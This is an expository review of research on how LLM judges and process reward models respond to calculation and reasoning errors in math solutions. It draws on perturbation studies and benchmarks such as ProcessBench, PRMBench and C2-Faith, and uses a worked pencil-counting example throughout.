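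Garcia's edits included adding one to numbers and swapping plus for minus. On grade-school problems, wrong steps in the first or middle third of the solution did not lower the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, while wrong steps in the last third cut it from 97% to 21%. Most of that drop appears to come from the solution's final sentence, which states the answer and which the edits also corrupted. When Garcia removed that sentence and kept the rest of the reasoning, edits to the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76.

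Garcia then combined correct or wrong steps with a correct or wrong answer sentence. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the right answer this often, in percent:

| Steps | Correct answer sentence | Wrong answer sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong | 95 | 2 |

A correct answer sentence almost fully made up for wrong steps, but correct steps did much less to make up for a wrong answer sentence. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when the answer came at the end of the solution, and 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a line above the question.

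If a study alters a step but keeps the correct final answer and finds no effect, it therefore shows only that altering the step made no difference when the correct answer was present. The model may have ignored the step, or used it but given the answer more weight. The CoT-Pass@k audit, in which changed numbers did not lower acceptance, can't separate these possibilities, because a correct final answer always followed the changed number. The truncated solutions also ended with the correct answer, which may be why their acceptance fell so little.

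A judge may pass a faulty solution because it misses the error, or because it detects the error but gives more weight to the correct final answer. The difference hardly matters to someone who only uses the verdicts, but it affects which remedy would work. Hiding the final answer could help in the second case but not in the first.

The evidence is mixed on which kind of judge is more common. Sun and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell sound solutions from flawed ones. GPT-oss-20B rejected 23% of the shuffled solutions, while a probe on its activations identified 84% of them, so the model seemed to have information that its verdicts did not reflect. But in another analysis of the model, probes did about as well as chance on the flawed solutions it had accepted, which is hard to reconcile with the first result.

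Garcia's test also differs from grading because the models read a solution and then answered the question, and copying a stated answer is a sensible way to do that. The effect was weaker in larger models, and Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong answer only 1% of the time. The off-by-one test by Sun and colleagues is better evidence about grading, and in that test the largest judge reacted most strongly to the answer.

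Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked eight models to find the first false step in each of 237 solutions to hard physics questions. In one condition, the judges saw each solution one step at a time with later steps hidden, so they judged the earlier steps without knowing the conclusion. Their balanced accuracy was 0.614 in this condition and 0.637 when they saw the whole solution. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of error-free ones passed, and chance is 0.5. Hiding the conclusion did not help, although this condition also required a separate decision at every step, which gives false alarms more chances to accumulate.

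### Most natural errors leave the answer standing

The audit and Sun and colleagues both used solutions with planted errors. Errors that models make on their own may be less serious, and a judge is arguably right to pass a solution with a harmless slip. Yeadon and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection because they planted no errors in their solutions, which were written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists marked the first false step in most of the solutions, and two language models marked it in all of them by debating. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

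Twenty-four of the 154 solutions with a correct answer contained an error. The table groups these 24 by the role of the error and shows how often the eight judges flagged them with and without access to the correct answer.

| Role of the error | Solutions | Flagged without the answer (%) | Flagged with the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory, or repaired later | 8 | 45.3 | 35.9 |
| In a supplementary claim | 7 | 44.6 | 37.5 |
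| Numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect the conclusion | 7 | 57.1 | 55.4 |
| Broke the argument | 2 | 87.5 | 56.2 |

One model falsely claimed that a certain matrix has rank one, but several steps later it calculated the rank correctly and used that value. One model made an algebraic error by putting the same wrong factor, equal to 1 or −1, into two halves of a calculation. The two copies multiplied to 1, so they did not affect the answer.

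In the two serious cases, the model reached the correct answer by luck. One question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model argued that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity, and answered "down". The answer was correct because the frequency also falls. The other question asked how many solutions of an equation lie below 14. The model claimed that two of the solutions are exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

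On these figures, a judge that rejected every solution with an error would reject 22 whose conclusions still stood to catch 2 with a broken argument. Some researchers allow for minor errors in their definitions. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people look for correct answers reached by flawed reasoning. Calculation errors counted as flaws, but the annotators could disregard minor errors that did not affect the final answer.

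There are only 24 solutions, and their labels are uncertain. The lead author decided the labels for 16 of them, and the biggest source of disagreement in the pilot study was which errors count as exploration. The labels also mark only the first false step, so a solution whose first error is harmless could contain a worse one later.

The judges also flagged about a third of the solutions with no error, so their flag rates should be compared with that baseline. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which passed 93% of the unedited solutions in the CoT-Pass@k audit, flagged 92% of the error-free ones here. The subject and the prompt were both different, and a judge that looks lenient under one prompt can be very strict under another. On the correct-answer solutions alone, the eight judges' balanced accuracy was 0.586, not far above chance, so a pass is weak evidence that a judge detected the error and classified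 it as harmless.

### When a harmless slip should lower the score

Whether the pencil solution should lose points for the wrong 442 depends on what the score is for. If the score measures only whether the final answer is right, the solution should lose none, because a customer asking how many pencils are left still gets the correct answer, 375.

Checking the steps may not help much in picking solutions with correct answers. In *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model chose the best of eight candidate solutions. The chosen answers were right 51.1% of the time when it judged each solution as a whole, 50.3% when it judged step by step, and 52.0% when the two methods were combined. These differences are small enough to be noise.

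This leniency is safe only when someone already knows that the answer is right. Of the 107 physics solutions that contained an error, 83 reached a wrong answer. All 130 solutions without an error reached the right one. A grader that finds an error and has no answer to compare with should therefore be less confident that the answer is correct, even though the error may be harmless.

Training on step scores is different because the scores change what the model writes. If a PRM gives "24 × 18 = 442" a high score because the solution recovers, training makes that line more likely, including in solutions that go on to use 442. Training on final answers alone can also reward faulty steps when the answer is correct. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined a small model trained that way and sorted its correct answers with flawed reasoning into six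 recurring types. In one type, miracle steps, the model reaches a crucial step or the final answer through working that the human annotators could not connect to it. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own correct answers may seem to be learning to reason when it is only learning to produce answers.

The eight exploratory or repaired errors are harder to handle in training. Trying an approach, finding that it fails and correcting it is useful, and penalizing the false start could teach a model to stop writing such attempts down. A step scorer could reasonably give the false line a low score and the correction a high one, but taking the minimum over steps would then give the whole solution a low score.

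A slip also matters when someone reuses the intermediate value. If the shop later packs its original stock into cartons of 36, the true total of 432 fills exactly 12 cartons, but the mistaken total of 442 would require a thirteenth. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses a separate error category for steps that build on a miscalculated value, since these can turn a small mistake into a larger one. In the physics example, the model's claim that the two nearly equal solutions are equal did not affect the count of solutions below 14, but it would have produced a wrong count if the question had asked how many lie below 11.8.

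When the purpose is to grade a method, as in a school exam or a proof, a slip should affect the score equally whether or not the final answer is correct. The grading prompt that Sun and colleagues used includes an example that earns 2 out of 3 for sound reasoning with one minor calculation error, even though its final answer is wrong. By that standard, the pencil solution with 442 in an intermediate step should also lose a mark.

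Judges tend to be more generous when the final answer is right. In one case from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a student found the correct area of a triangle but left out work the marking scheme required, including solving for the side lengths and ruling out an invalid condition. Gemini inferred the missing algebra from the correct answer and gave full credit, while the human grader marked only what was on the page. A judge that identifies an error may still deduct too little for it.

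### What a reference answer can and cannot show

Giving a judge a reference answer cannot reveal an error that leaves the final answer unchanged. Yeadon and colleagues calculated how a checker would perform if it flagged a solution exactly when its final answer differed from the reference. It would reach a balanced accuracy of 0.888, higher than any of their eight judges achieved without the reference, but it would miss all 24 solutions that contained an error and still had a correct answer.

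A reference helped the judges in the same uneven way. It raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 29.9 points, but on the 24 solutions with correct answers and faulty steps, the share fell from about 52% to 44%. The 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so the decline may not be real, but there is no sign of a benefit. The prompt had warned the judges that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

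The judges were less accurate with a wrong reference answer than with none. Yeadon and colleagues took 82 solutions with wrong answers and presented each solution's own answer as the verified one. The share flagged by seven of the judges was 65.9 points lower than with the true reference and 38.9 points lower than with no reference. In 177 cases, a judge had located the first error exactly without a reference, but in 98 of these it passed the solution when given the false one. When the researchers instead gave error-free solutions a conflicting false reference, flagging rose by 58.0 points, and more than four fifths of the new flags were for a correct step in the middle of the working. Wrong references are common enough for this to matter. The researchers closely reviewed 99 reference answers from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 to be incorrect or physically defective.

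A judge given a full reference solution, rather than only a reference answer, could compare the 432 in it with 442. But the comparison works only if both solutions use the same method. A student who first sets aside three full boxes and three loose pencils, then counts the 20 full boxes and 15 pencils that remain, never writes 432.

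## Process reward models given altered numbers and altered reasoning

A process reward model (PRM) outputs a numerical score, so researchers can alter its input and measure how much the score changes, even when the verdict would stay the same. Most such tests did not change the numbers in the solution, so a large score change in them is not necessarily a response to a calculation error. The table shows each kind of change applied to the pencil problem, where the correct answer is 375.

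| Change | In the pencil problem | Does a number in the solution change? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording edited | "Multiply 24 by 18" becomes "Find the product of 24 and 18" | No |
| Question removed | The PRM receives only the solution | No |
| Question swapped | The question is about a rope, the solution is about pencils | No |
| Question's numbers replaced | The question gives 31 boxes of 12, the solution still multiplies 24 by 18 | No |
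| Premise invented | A step adds "assuming each box holds more than 20 pencils" | No |
| Steps removed | The solution stops after the multiplication | No, but some disappear |
| Mistake by the model that wrote the solution | 24 × 18 = 442, then 442 − 57 = 385 | Often, and later numbers change with it |
| Final answer edited | The steps reach 375 but the stated answer is 376 | Yes, exactly one |

None of these changes is the intermediate numeric error, so the evidence on how PRMs respond to that error is indirect.

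### Changing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, altered the question and the steps separately. For their main comparison, a small Qwen model wrote 32 solutions per question for four problem sets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH500 (competition problems), OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) and an English version of China's 2023 college entrance exam. A Skywork PRM with 1.5 billion parameters scored each solution, with the last step's score used for the whole solution. The researchers then altered the input, scored it again and recorded the absolute difference between the two scores.

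Removing the question changed the scores least, swapping it for another question changed them moderately, and replacing its numbers with random values changed them most, especially on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues show the absolute score differences as density plots, without averages, and absolute differences do not show whether a score rose or fell.

Removing steps also had a large effect. Scores changed most when only the final answer was left, particularly on MATH500 and OlympiadBench, so this PRM was not scoring the answer alone. Removing the second half of the steps often changed scores more than removing the first half. But the second half also contains the final answer, and Garcia's experiments suggest that a missing answer can account for much of an effect that seems to come from missing steps.

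Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether the input is consistent and make little use of the question. A solution usually repeats the facts it uses, so if the question is missing, a PRM can infer most of it from "24 boxes × 18 pencils = 432 pencils", and nothing contradicts the solution. If the question gives 31 boxes of 12, the solution conflicts with it from the first line.

Replacing the question's numbers is a very different test from changing one number in the solution. The solution's equations all remain true, but they answer a different question. A PRM can detect this without arithmetic by comparing 24 and 18 with 31 and 12. The mismatch also affects several numbers at once and makes the final answer wrong. Among the reference cases, it is closest to the copied-number error, but more extreme. With the intermediate numeric error, the solution copies everything correctly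 from the question, so the PRM has to multiply 24 by 18 or notice that 442 − 57 is not 375. A PRM could therefore detect replaced question numbers every time without ever detecting an intermediate numeric error.

The score should fall when the question's numbers change, because the solution no longer answers the question. The large drops on GSM8K therefore suggest that the PRM was working properly, at least for this kind of fault.

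Xu and colleagues also measured how the changes affected best-of-N sampling. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math (university-level science and mathematics problems). The Skywork PRM chose among 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. An outcome reward model and a PRM, both built on Llama 3.1, chose among 8 solutions by a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

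| Input to the reward model | Skywork PRM | Llama outcome reward model | Llama PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question swapped | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Removing the question lowered accuracy by 0.4 points with the Skywork PRM, about a fifth of the 2.1 points the PRM had added. The loss was about a quarter of the gain for the Llama PRM and three tenths for the outcome reward model. Some of these differences are probably noise. On MATH500, the Skywork PRM picked correct answers slightly more often without the question (86.0%) than with it (85.4%).

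With a swapped question, the two Llama reward models chose worse answers than the generator gave without selection. A reward model that ignored the question would not have been misled by the wrong one, so these models seem to use the question when they have it and choose fairly well without it. This is a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Xu and colleagues did not run best-of-N sampling with altered numbers in the question, so the effect of that change on selection is unknown.

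### Rewording, mismatched questions and invented premises

Tiwari and colleagues measured the direction of each change as well as its size. They started from solutions in ProcessBench, a benchmark of model-written mathematical solutions, and had GPT-4o make eight kinds of edit. GPT-4o also checked that each edit was of the intended kind, and the researchers inspected every pair whose score moved by more than 0.5. They tested two PRMs with 7 billion parameters each, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The average score changes were:

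| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question swapped | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question's numbers replaced | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Premise invented | −0.78 | −0.15 |

The four edits that preserved the meaning changed the great majority of scores by less than 0.1, which gives a baseline for other tests. If changing a digit lowered one of these PRMs' scores by 0.03, the drop would be no larger than the effect of rephrasing a sentence.

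In one problem from the question-number test, Jeff works 3 miles from home and walks there and back 5 times a week. The edited question changed these numbers to 8 miles and 7 times, but the solution still began with 3 miles. Qwen's scores dropped by an average of 0.85, which is close to the maximum. Scores cannot go below zero, so the original solutions must have averaged at least 0.85, and the edits removed nearly all of that.

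The results for swapped questions are less clear. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalized the mismatch, with score changes peaking at about −0.8, while most of Qwen's scores barely moved. But their table of averages shows a smaller drop for Skywork than for Qwen. Skywork's average change was −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of its scores could have fallen by 0.8 or more, which is hard to reconcile with the written account. The claim that Skywork is better than Qwen at catching a mismatched question therefore needs a second test. Xu and colleagues' best-of-N results do suggest that the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM responds to mismatches, because swapping the question removed nearly all of its benefit.

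Both PRMs reacted more strongly to changed numbers in the question than to an unrelated question, as the smaller Skywork model did in the earlier study. This seems backwards, since a solution about pencils is a worse answer to a question about rope than to one about 31 boxes of pencils. One possible reason is that a question with altered numbers contradicts the solution at a particular point, whereas an unrelated question has so little in common with it that the PRM may score the solution much as it would with no question at all.

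Invented premises divided the models more sharply. In Tiwari and colleagues' example, the first step of a remainder problem gains an unsupported assumption that the variables a and b both exceed 20, but no number in the calculation changes. Qwen's scores formed two groups, one that fell by the full 1.0 and one that hardly moved. If every score did one or the other, the average change of −0.78 would mean that Qwen penalized roughly four solutions in five.

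Some of the misses may be reasonable, because an invented assumption that no later step uses does not affect the answer. GPT-4o checked that the assumption was present, but not that later steps relied on it. The scoring rules also contributed to the difference between the models. Qwen's score was the minimum across steps, so a bad first step could lower it directly. Skywork's was the score of the last step, which a bad first step could affect only through the PRM's estimate at the end.

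Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing and do not verify reasoning. The perturbation results alone support a narrower conclusion. Qwen rejected nearly all solutions that did not match the question's numbers, which is hard to explain by fluency because the solution text was identical in both versions.

### Calculation errors in ProcessBench and PRMBench

Benchmarks in which graders must find a mistake come closer to testing calculation errors. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (another olympiad-level set). Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or marked the solution as correct. A grader must find the same step. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on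 faulty and correct solutions, so a grader that passes everything scores zero.

Wrong calculations count as errors in ProcessBench, along with invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications. The annotators did not record the type of each error, because Zheng and colleagues considered the categories too hard to apply, so there is no score for calculation errors alone.

The original results are from an earlier generation of models. The best PRM averaged 56.5 across the four problem sets, the widely used Math-Shepherd PRM averaged 31.5, and OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted as a judge, averaged 87.9. For small errors, separate results for faulty and correct solutions are more informative. On GSM8K, where the mathematics is mostly arithmetic, the same top PRM passed 95.3% of correct solutions but located the first error in only 53.1% of faulty ones. o1-mini passed 97.9% of correct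 solutions and located the first error in 88.9% of faulty ones. The PRM's main weakness was missing errors, which would leave its score unchanged after a number goes wrong.

PRMs have since improved. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 73.5 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and 69.5 for its own model, PathFinder-PRM. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) still found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the strongest overall of the PRMs it compared, although its own method did better on the MATH problems. It attributes Qwen's lead to large-scale step labels. o1-mini has long been superseded, so its 87.9 probably understates what current judges can do.

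ProcessBench also shows how often solutions reach the correct answer despite a mistake. Half of the solutions that Zheng and colleagues selected had a correct final answer. Of these, 3.5% had a faulty step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, for a total of 521 out of 1,700. These 521 are the closest naturally occurring counterpart to the intermediate numeric error, since all of them would pass a check against an answer key, but an unknown number have a gap in the argument and no wrong value.

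For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions, producing 6,216 test cases in nine error categories. None of the categories covers calculation errors alone. The two closest are empirical soundness, where a step contradicts an established fact, and step consistency, where two steps contradict each other. A solution that calculates 432 and later uses 442 would be a step consistency error. In the original results, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 73.7 on empirical soundness and 71.1 on step consistency, while people scored 84.8 and 85.0.

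These scores don't measure the response to a single changed digit either, because GPT-4o rewrote whole steps and the altered solutions had about two wrong steps on average. Across all nine categories, Google's Gemini 2.0 Thinking was the best model in the original study, with a score of 68.8 compared with 83.8 for people. Among smaller PRMs, PathFinder-PRM later scored 67.7, compared with 65.5 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM.

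Pala and colleagues trained PathFinder-PRM to classify errors before scoring a step. It first predicts whether the step contains a math error, which includes wrong arithmetic, and whether it contains a consistency error, such as a conflict with the question or an earlier step. Writing "24 × 18 = 442" would be a math error, while using 16 where the question gives 18 would be a consistency error. The model then scores the step with those two predictions as additional input. Most of the benefit came from detecting errors before scoring. Merging the two error types into one lowered the overall PRMBench score only from 67.7 to 67.3, but having the model predict everything in one pass lowered it to 64.9.

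*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, labels calculation errors separately. People marked the first error and its type in 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. Computational errors make up 8.8% of errors overall but 46.5% in chemistry, where problems often require several calculations in a row. Across all error types, PRMs tended to overlook mistakes and LLM judges tended to report too many. The ProcessBench results on GSM8K show the same tendency for PRMs.

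### Reading a solution in both directions

A PRM normally scores each step using only the question and the steps before it, so it cannot lower an earlier step's score when a later step contradicts it. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) added a second pass in which the model reads the steps in reverse order and scores each one using the question and the steps after it. A small additional network then weighs and combines the two scores for each step.

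One example is a calculation error in a problem that asks for the largest value of c for which −2 is in the range of f(x) = x² + 3x + c. The minimum of f is c − b²/4a = c − 9/4 = c − 2.25. The range includes −2 only if this minimum is at most −2, so the correct answer is c = 0.25. The solution instead gives the minimum as c − 4.5, as if it had divided 9 by 2, and gets c = 2.5.

The left-to-right PRM scored the wrong step 0.46, the right-to-left PRM scored it 0.05, and the combined score was also 0.05. The right-to-left pass starts with the final answer, 2.5. That answer fails a simple check, because x² + 3x + 2.5 never goes below 0.25. The PRM may have learned something equivalent to this check, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

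The difference between the two scores is smaller in practice than it looks. With the common threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.46 also marks the step as wrong. The left-to-right PRM then gave the next two steps 0.01 and 0.00, so taking the minimum would have rejected the whole solution anyway. The reverse pass mainly helped locate the error firmly at the step where it occurred, which matters more when a developer uses each step's score as a training reward.

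In the paper's failure case, a circle's area divided by its circumference is 20, and the problem asks for the radius. The solution correctly writes πr²/(2πr) = 20, simplifies it to r/2 = 20, and gets r = 40. It then drops the 2, writes r²/r = 20, and concludes that r = 20. The left-to-right PRM scored the wrong step 0.01, but the right-to-left PRM scored it 0.63, and the combined score was 0.18. Zhang, Gao and colleagues explain that r = 20 does follow from r²/r = 20, so the step looks consistent when evaluated backwards from the answer. The right-to-left PRM did score the final line 0.01, so it rejected the answer without locating the source of the error.

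Both solutions dropped a factor of 2, and the PRM that was more confident about one was less reliable on the other. A PRM's reading direction can therefore greatly change the score it gives a calculation error, but two selected examples cannot show which direction is better for arithmetic. In tests across many solutions, the left-to-right PRM was more accurate near the end of a solution and the right-to-left PRM near the beginning, which may only be because each had read most of the text by then.

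In a third example, a left-to-right PRM missed a numerical contradiction. A sequence starts at 1, and each term is twice the previous one plus 1. The solution correctly lists the terms 1, 3, 7 and 15, but then proposes the formula 2n − 1, which gives 5 for the third term instead of 7, and offers a false proof by induction. The left-to-right PRM scored every step at least 0.99, while the reverse pass gave the conclusion 0.08.

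In the vertex and circle examples, the wrong value leads to a wrong answer, as in the carried-forward error. With the intermediate numeric error, the reverse pass would begin with the correct answer, 375, so it wouldn't have the clue that a wrong answer provides. It might still detect that 442 − 57 is not 375. These PRMs were also weak by current standards. With the Qwen model that Zhang, Gao and colleagues used for their ProcessBench tests, adding the reverse pass raised the average F1 from 24.6 to 30.2.

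### A reward that favors the correct version

An October 2026 experiment seems to show that a grader can be very sensitive to a minimal error. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* trained a small Qwen model using as its reward the logarithm of the probability that DeepSeek V4 Flash assigns to having written the response itself. DeepSeek never judges whether the response is correct. The reward applies to the whole response, so it is not a PRM score.

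The researchers took 100 correct responses in each of four subjects and made each one wrong with a single small edit. They also made copies of both versions with a short label at the top, to compare the effect of an error with the effect of formatting. The correct version received the higher reward in 91.5% of comparisons for commonsense questions, 98.0% for GSM8K, 95.0% for Python programs and 100% for database queries.

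The GSM8K edit introduced only a final-answer error, changing the stated answer from n to n + 1. In one example, the working reaches 796 but the stated answer becomes 797. On average, the edit lowered DeepSeek's probability of claiming the response by a factor of about 12, while adding the label changed it by a factor of about 2. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* acknowledges that DeepSeek may have been reacting to the contradiction between the working and the stated answer.

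The result is therefore compatible with the audit of CoT-Pass@k, where the same DeepSeek model rejected most wrong final answers but passed solutions with a wrong number in the middle as often as unedited ones. The model was given different questions in the two experiments, and in the reward experiment it answered with a single token, without reasoning first. In both, it responded strongly to a wrong number in the final answer.

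The edits to Python programs are better evidence that a grader can respond to a small change inside the work, because a program has no separate final answer. Most of these edits altered one operator, such as changing a + b to a − b, so the program computed the wrong thing without contradicting itself. For four of the 100 programs, no such edit produced a failure, so the researchers instead inserted a line that makes the program stop with an error. However, a short program is much easier to check than a long mathematical solution.

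The reward was less reliable on mistakes that the small Qwen model made itself. In one training run, the researchers compared rewards on GSM8K questions that the model had answered both correctly and incorrectly. The correct responses had the higher average reward on 83.0% of these questions, compared with 98.0% of the edited pairs. Unlike the edited pairs, the responses to a question also differed in wording and length. But when a model's own wrong answer follows from its working, as it usually does, the last line contains no contradiction for DeepSeek to react to.

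## Finding the wrong step and deducting for it

To score a faulty solution properly, a grader has to notice that something is wrong, find the faulty step, and deduct the right number of marks. A single score combines these three tasks. In the pencil problem, the error in 24 × 18 = 442 is carried forward to an answer of 385. The grader has to trace the fault to the multiplication, because the subtraction is correct for 442, and then decide how many marks to deduct, which teachers disagree about. A grader that gives full marks may have failed at any of the three tasks, and one that deducts marks may have done so for a fault the solution doesn't have.

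Researchers can test separately whether a judge notices an error, locates it and deducts for it. They can ask whether a solution contains a mistake, ask for the number of the first wrong step, and compare the judge's mark with a teacher's. For example, Li, Wang and colleagues defined four tasks for identifying and correcting errors in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* and ran eleven models on them.

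### One altered step in a short solution

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested noticing and locating errors in the same altered solutions. They began with PRM800K, the step marks that Lightman and colleagues collected, and kept 450 solutions in which people had marked every step as correct and useful. The typical solution had 13 steps. A language model rewrote one step in each so that it sounded natural but no longer followed from the steps before it. The model could flip a comparison, swap two quantities, apply the wrong rule or add an unjustified assumption. It never altered the last step, and the later steps stayed the same, so the solution still ended at its original answer, as it does with an intermediate numeric error.

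The judges were GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from OpenAI and DeepSeek-V3.1, all since superseded. In one test, a judge read the solution as far as the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the other, it read the whole solution and gave the number of the first step that did not follow, or reported that they all did. Mittal and Arike repeated both tests on the original solutions, where any objection is a false alarm. The results, in percent, were:

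| Test | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step: flagged the altered step | 82.7 | 94.7 | 92.0 |
| One step: flagged the original step | 11.4 | 29.6 | 10.4 |
| Whole solution: flagged the altered version | 89.3 | 88.4 | 94.2 |
| Whole solution: flagged the original version | 54.9 | 49.3 | 40.4 |
| Whole solution: named the altered step | 57.6 | 55.8 | 68.0 |

When the judges saw one step at a time, all three flagged the rewritten step in the same 79.8% of examples. Mittal and Arike treat this as evidence that the rewritten steps contain real errors. The argument is partly circular because the evidence comes from the judges under test. These judges also objected to many correct steps.

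Mittal and Arike also suggest that the judges miss different errors, so combining them could raise detection above 98%. But o4-mini missed about 36 of the 450 altered steps, and at least one other judge missed 32 of those too. A panel that objected whenever any member did would also repeat every member's false alarms, and DeepSeek-V3.1 alone objected to 29.6% of the correct steps.

The judges flagged 88% to 94% of the altered solutions but correctly named the altered step in only 56% to 68%. Some of the wrong answers were close, but about a fifth of the steps the judges named were three or more steps away from the real error. On average, each judge named a step that came too early.

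The false alarms probably explain much of this. The judge had to report the first step that did not follow, so a judge that flags errors in half of all sound solutions will often report a sound step that comes before the altered one. Some of these flags may be fair under the prompt's wording, which defined a step as faulty if it did not follow logically from the ones before it. On a strict reading, a correct step that skips some algebra can fail that test.

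Subtracting the false alarms gives a better measure of how well each judge told incorrect work from correct work. For single steps, the difference was 71 points for GPT-4.1, 65 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 82 for o4-mini. For whole solutions containing the same errors, it fell to 34, 39 and 54 points.

The judges also seem to have applied a looser standard to each step when they were given the whole solution. If GPT-4.1 had flagged each of 13 steps independently, at the same rate as when it judged single steps, it would have flagged about 79% of the correct solutions, but it flagged 54.9%.

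### Errors in symbols and errors in words

Mittal and Arike then compared the altered steps that o4-mini caught with those it missed. Mathematical symbols made up a larger part of the steps it caught, with an average density of 0.235 compared with 0.139 for those it missed. The missed steps more often described a procedure in words such as "let", "cancel" or "substitute". A judge can check an equation against the previous line but may have nothing definite to check a sentence against.

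The kind of edit mattered less. When only numbers changed, o4-mini caught 93.1% of 130 altered steps, compared with 94.9% of 117 when an operator changed, such as plus to minus. The lowest rate for any kind of edit was 81.1%, for steps that the language model had reworded substantially, but there were only 37 of those.

The number changes are the closest match to a wrong digit in the pencil problem, but they are not all the same kind of error. One changed "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", where 5! means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Both equations are true, and the change is an error only because the solution needs 5!. This is more like miscopying a number than miscalculating, and checking the new equation with a calculator would not reveal it. Mittal and Arike do not separate changes like this from changes that produce a false equation.

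### Why these judges caught what others missed

These rates seem to conflict with the CoT-Pass@k audit, in which the judges accepted solutions with a changed number as often as the originals. The two studies used different models and differed in several other ways, and nobody has tested those differences one at a time.

The audit's random edits could land in abandoned attempts, but Mittal and Arike altered only steps that people had marked as moving the solution forward. They also instructed their language model to break the logic, so nearly all of their edits should have damaged the argument.

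The audit's solutions were also far longer than those in *C2-Faith*. The altered steps in *C2-Faith* averaged about 12 words, so a 13-step solution is roughly 150 words. A judge can recheck every line of that in a single response, but it probably can't do so for most of the audit's solutions.

*C2-Faith* found that the gap between detections and false alarms was 26 to 37 points smaller for its three judges when they saw the whole solution instead of one step. But the gap was still at least 34 points, while the audit found none, so the amount of the solution shown can't fully explain the audit's result.

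The judges in *C2-Faith* were also far stricter, objecting to between 40% and 55% of the sound solutions, while the audit's judges rejected at most 10%. Strictness alone can't produce a gap between sound and faulty solutions, because it would raise objections to both. However, a lenient judge might notice small faults and still object only to obvious ones. Length and the choice of step seem the most likely reasons for the rest of the difference, but that is an inference from the designs.

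### Random numbers in grade-school solutions

An earlier study, *Exposing the Achilles' Heel* (Singh, Nambi and Vineet, 2025), supports the idea that length matters. It used a program to change numbers in short solutions, and the judges caught most of the changes. The program applied six rules to introduce errors into correct solutions to word problems. One rule shuffled the numbers in a solution, and another replaced numbers with random values from 0 to 100. The judges had to decide whether the reasoning was correct, fix it if necessary and give the final answer.

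The table shows results for 93 GSM8K problems, whose reference solutions usually have about four steps. Singh and colleagues report F1 scores, where 1 means the model gave the right verdict on every solution in the group.

| Model | Correct solutions | Numbers shuffled | Numbers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
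| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

GPT-4o scored best on the altered solutions and worst on the correct ones, so part of its success came from objecting to many solutions. Claude 3 Opus did nearly as well when numbers had been replaced, and it raised far fewer false alarms. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, accepted almost everything. Singh and colleagues warn teachers that a model used as a tutor may tell students that correct work is wrong.

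These edits were much cruder than near misses. A random value from 0 to 100 could turn 432 pencils into 6, which a judge could reject without multiplying, since 24 boxes of 18 pencils obviously hold more than 6. The results therefore show that judges detect implausible numbers in short solutions, but not whether the same judges would detect a near miss such as 433.

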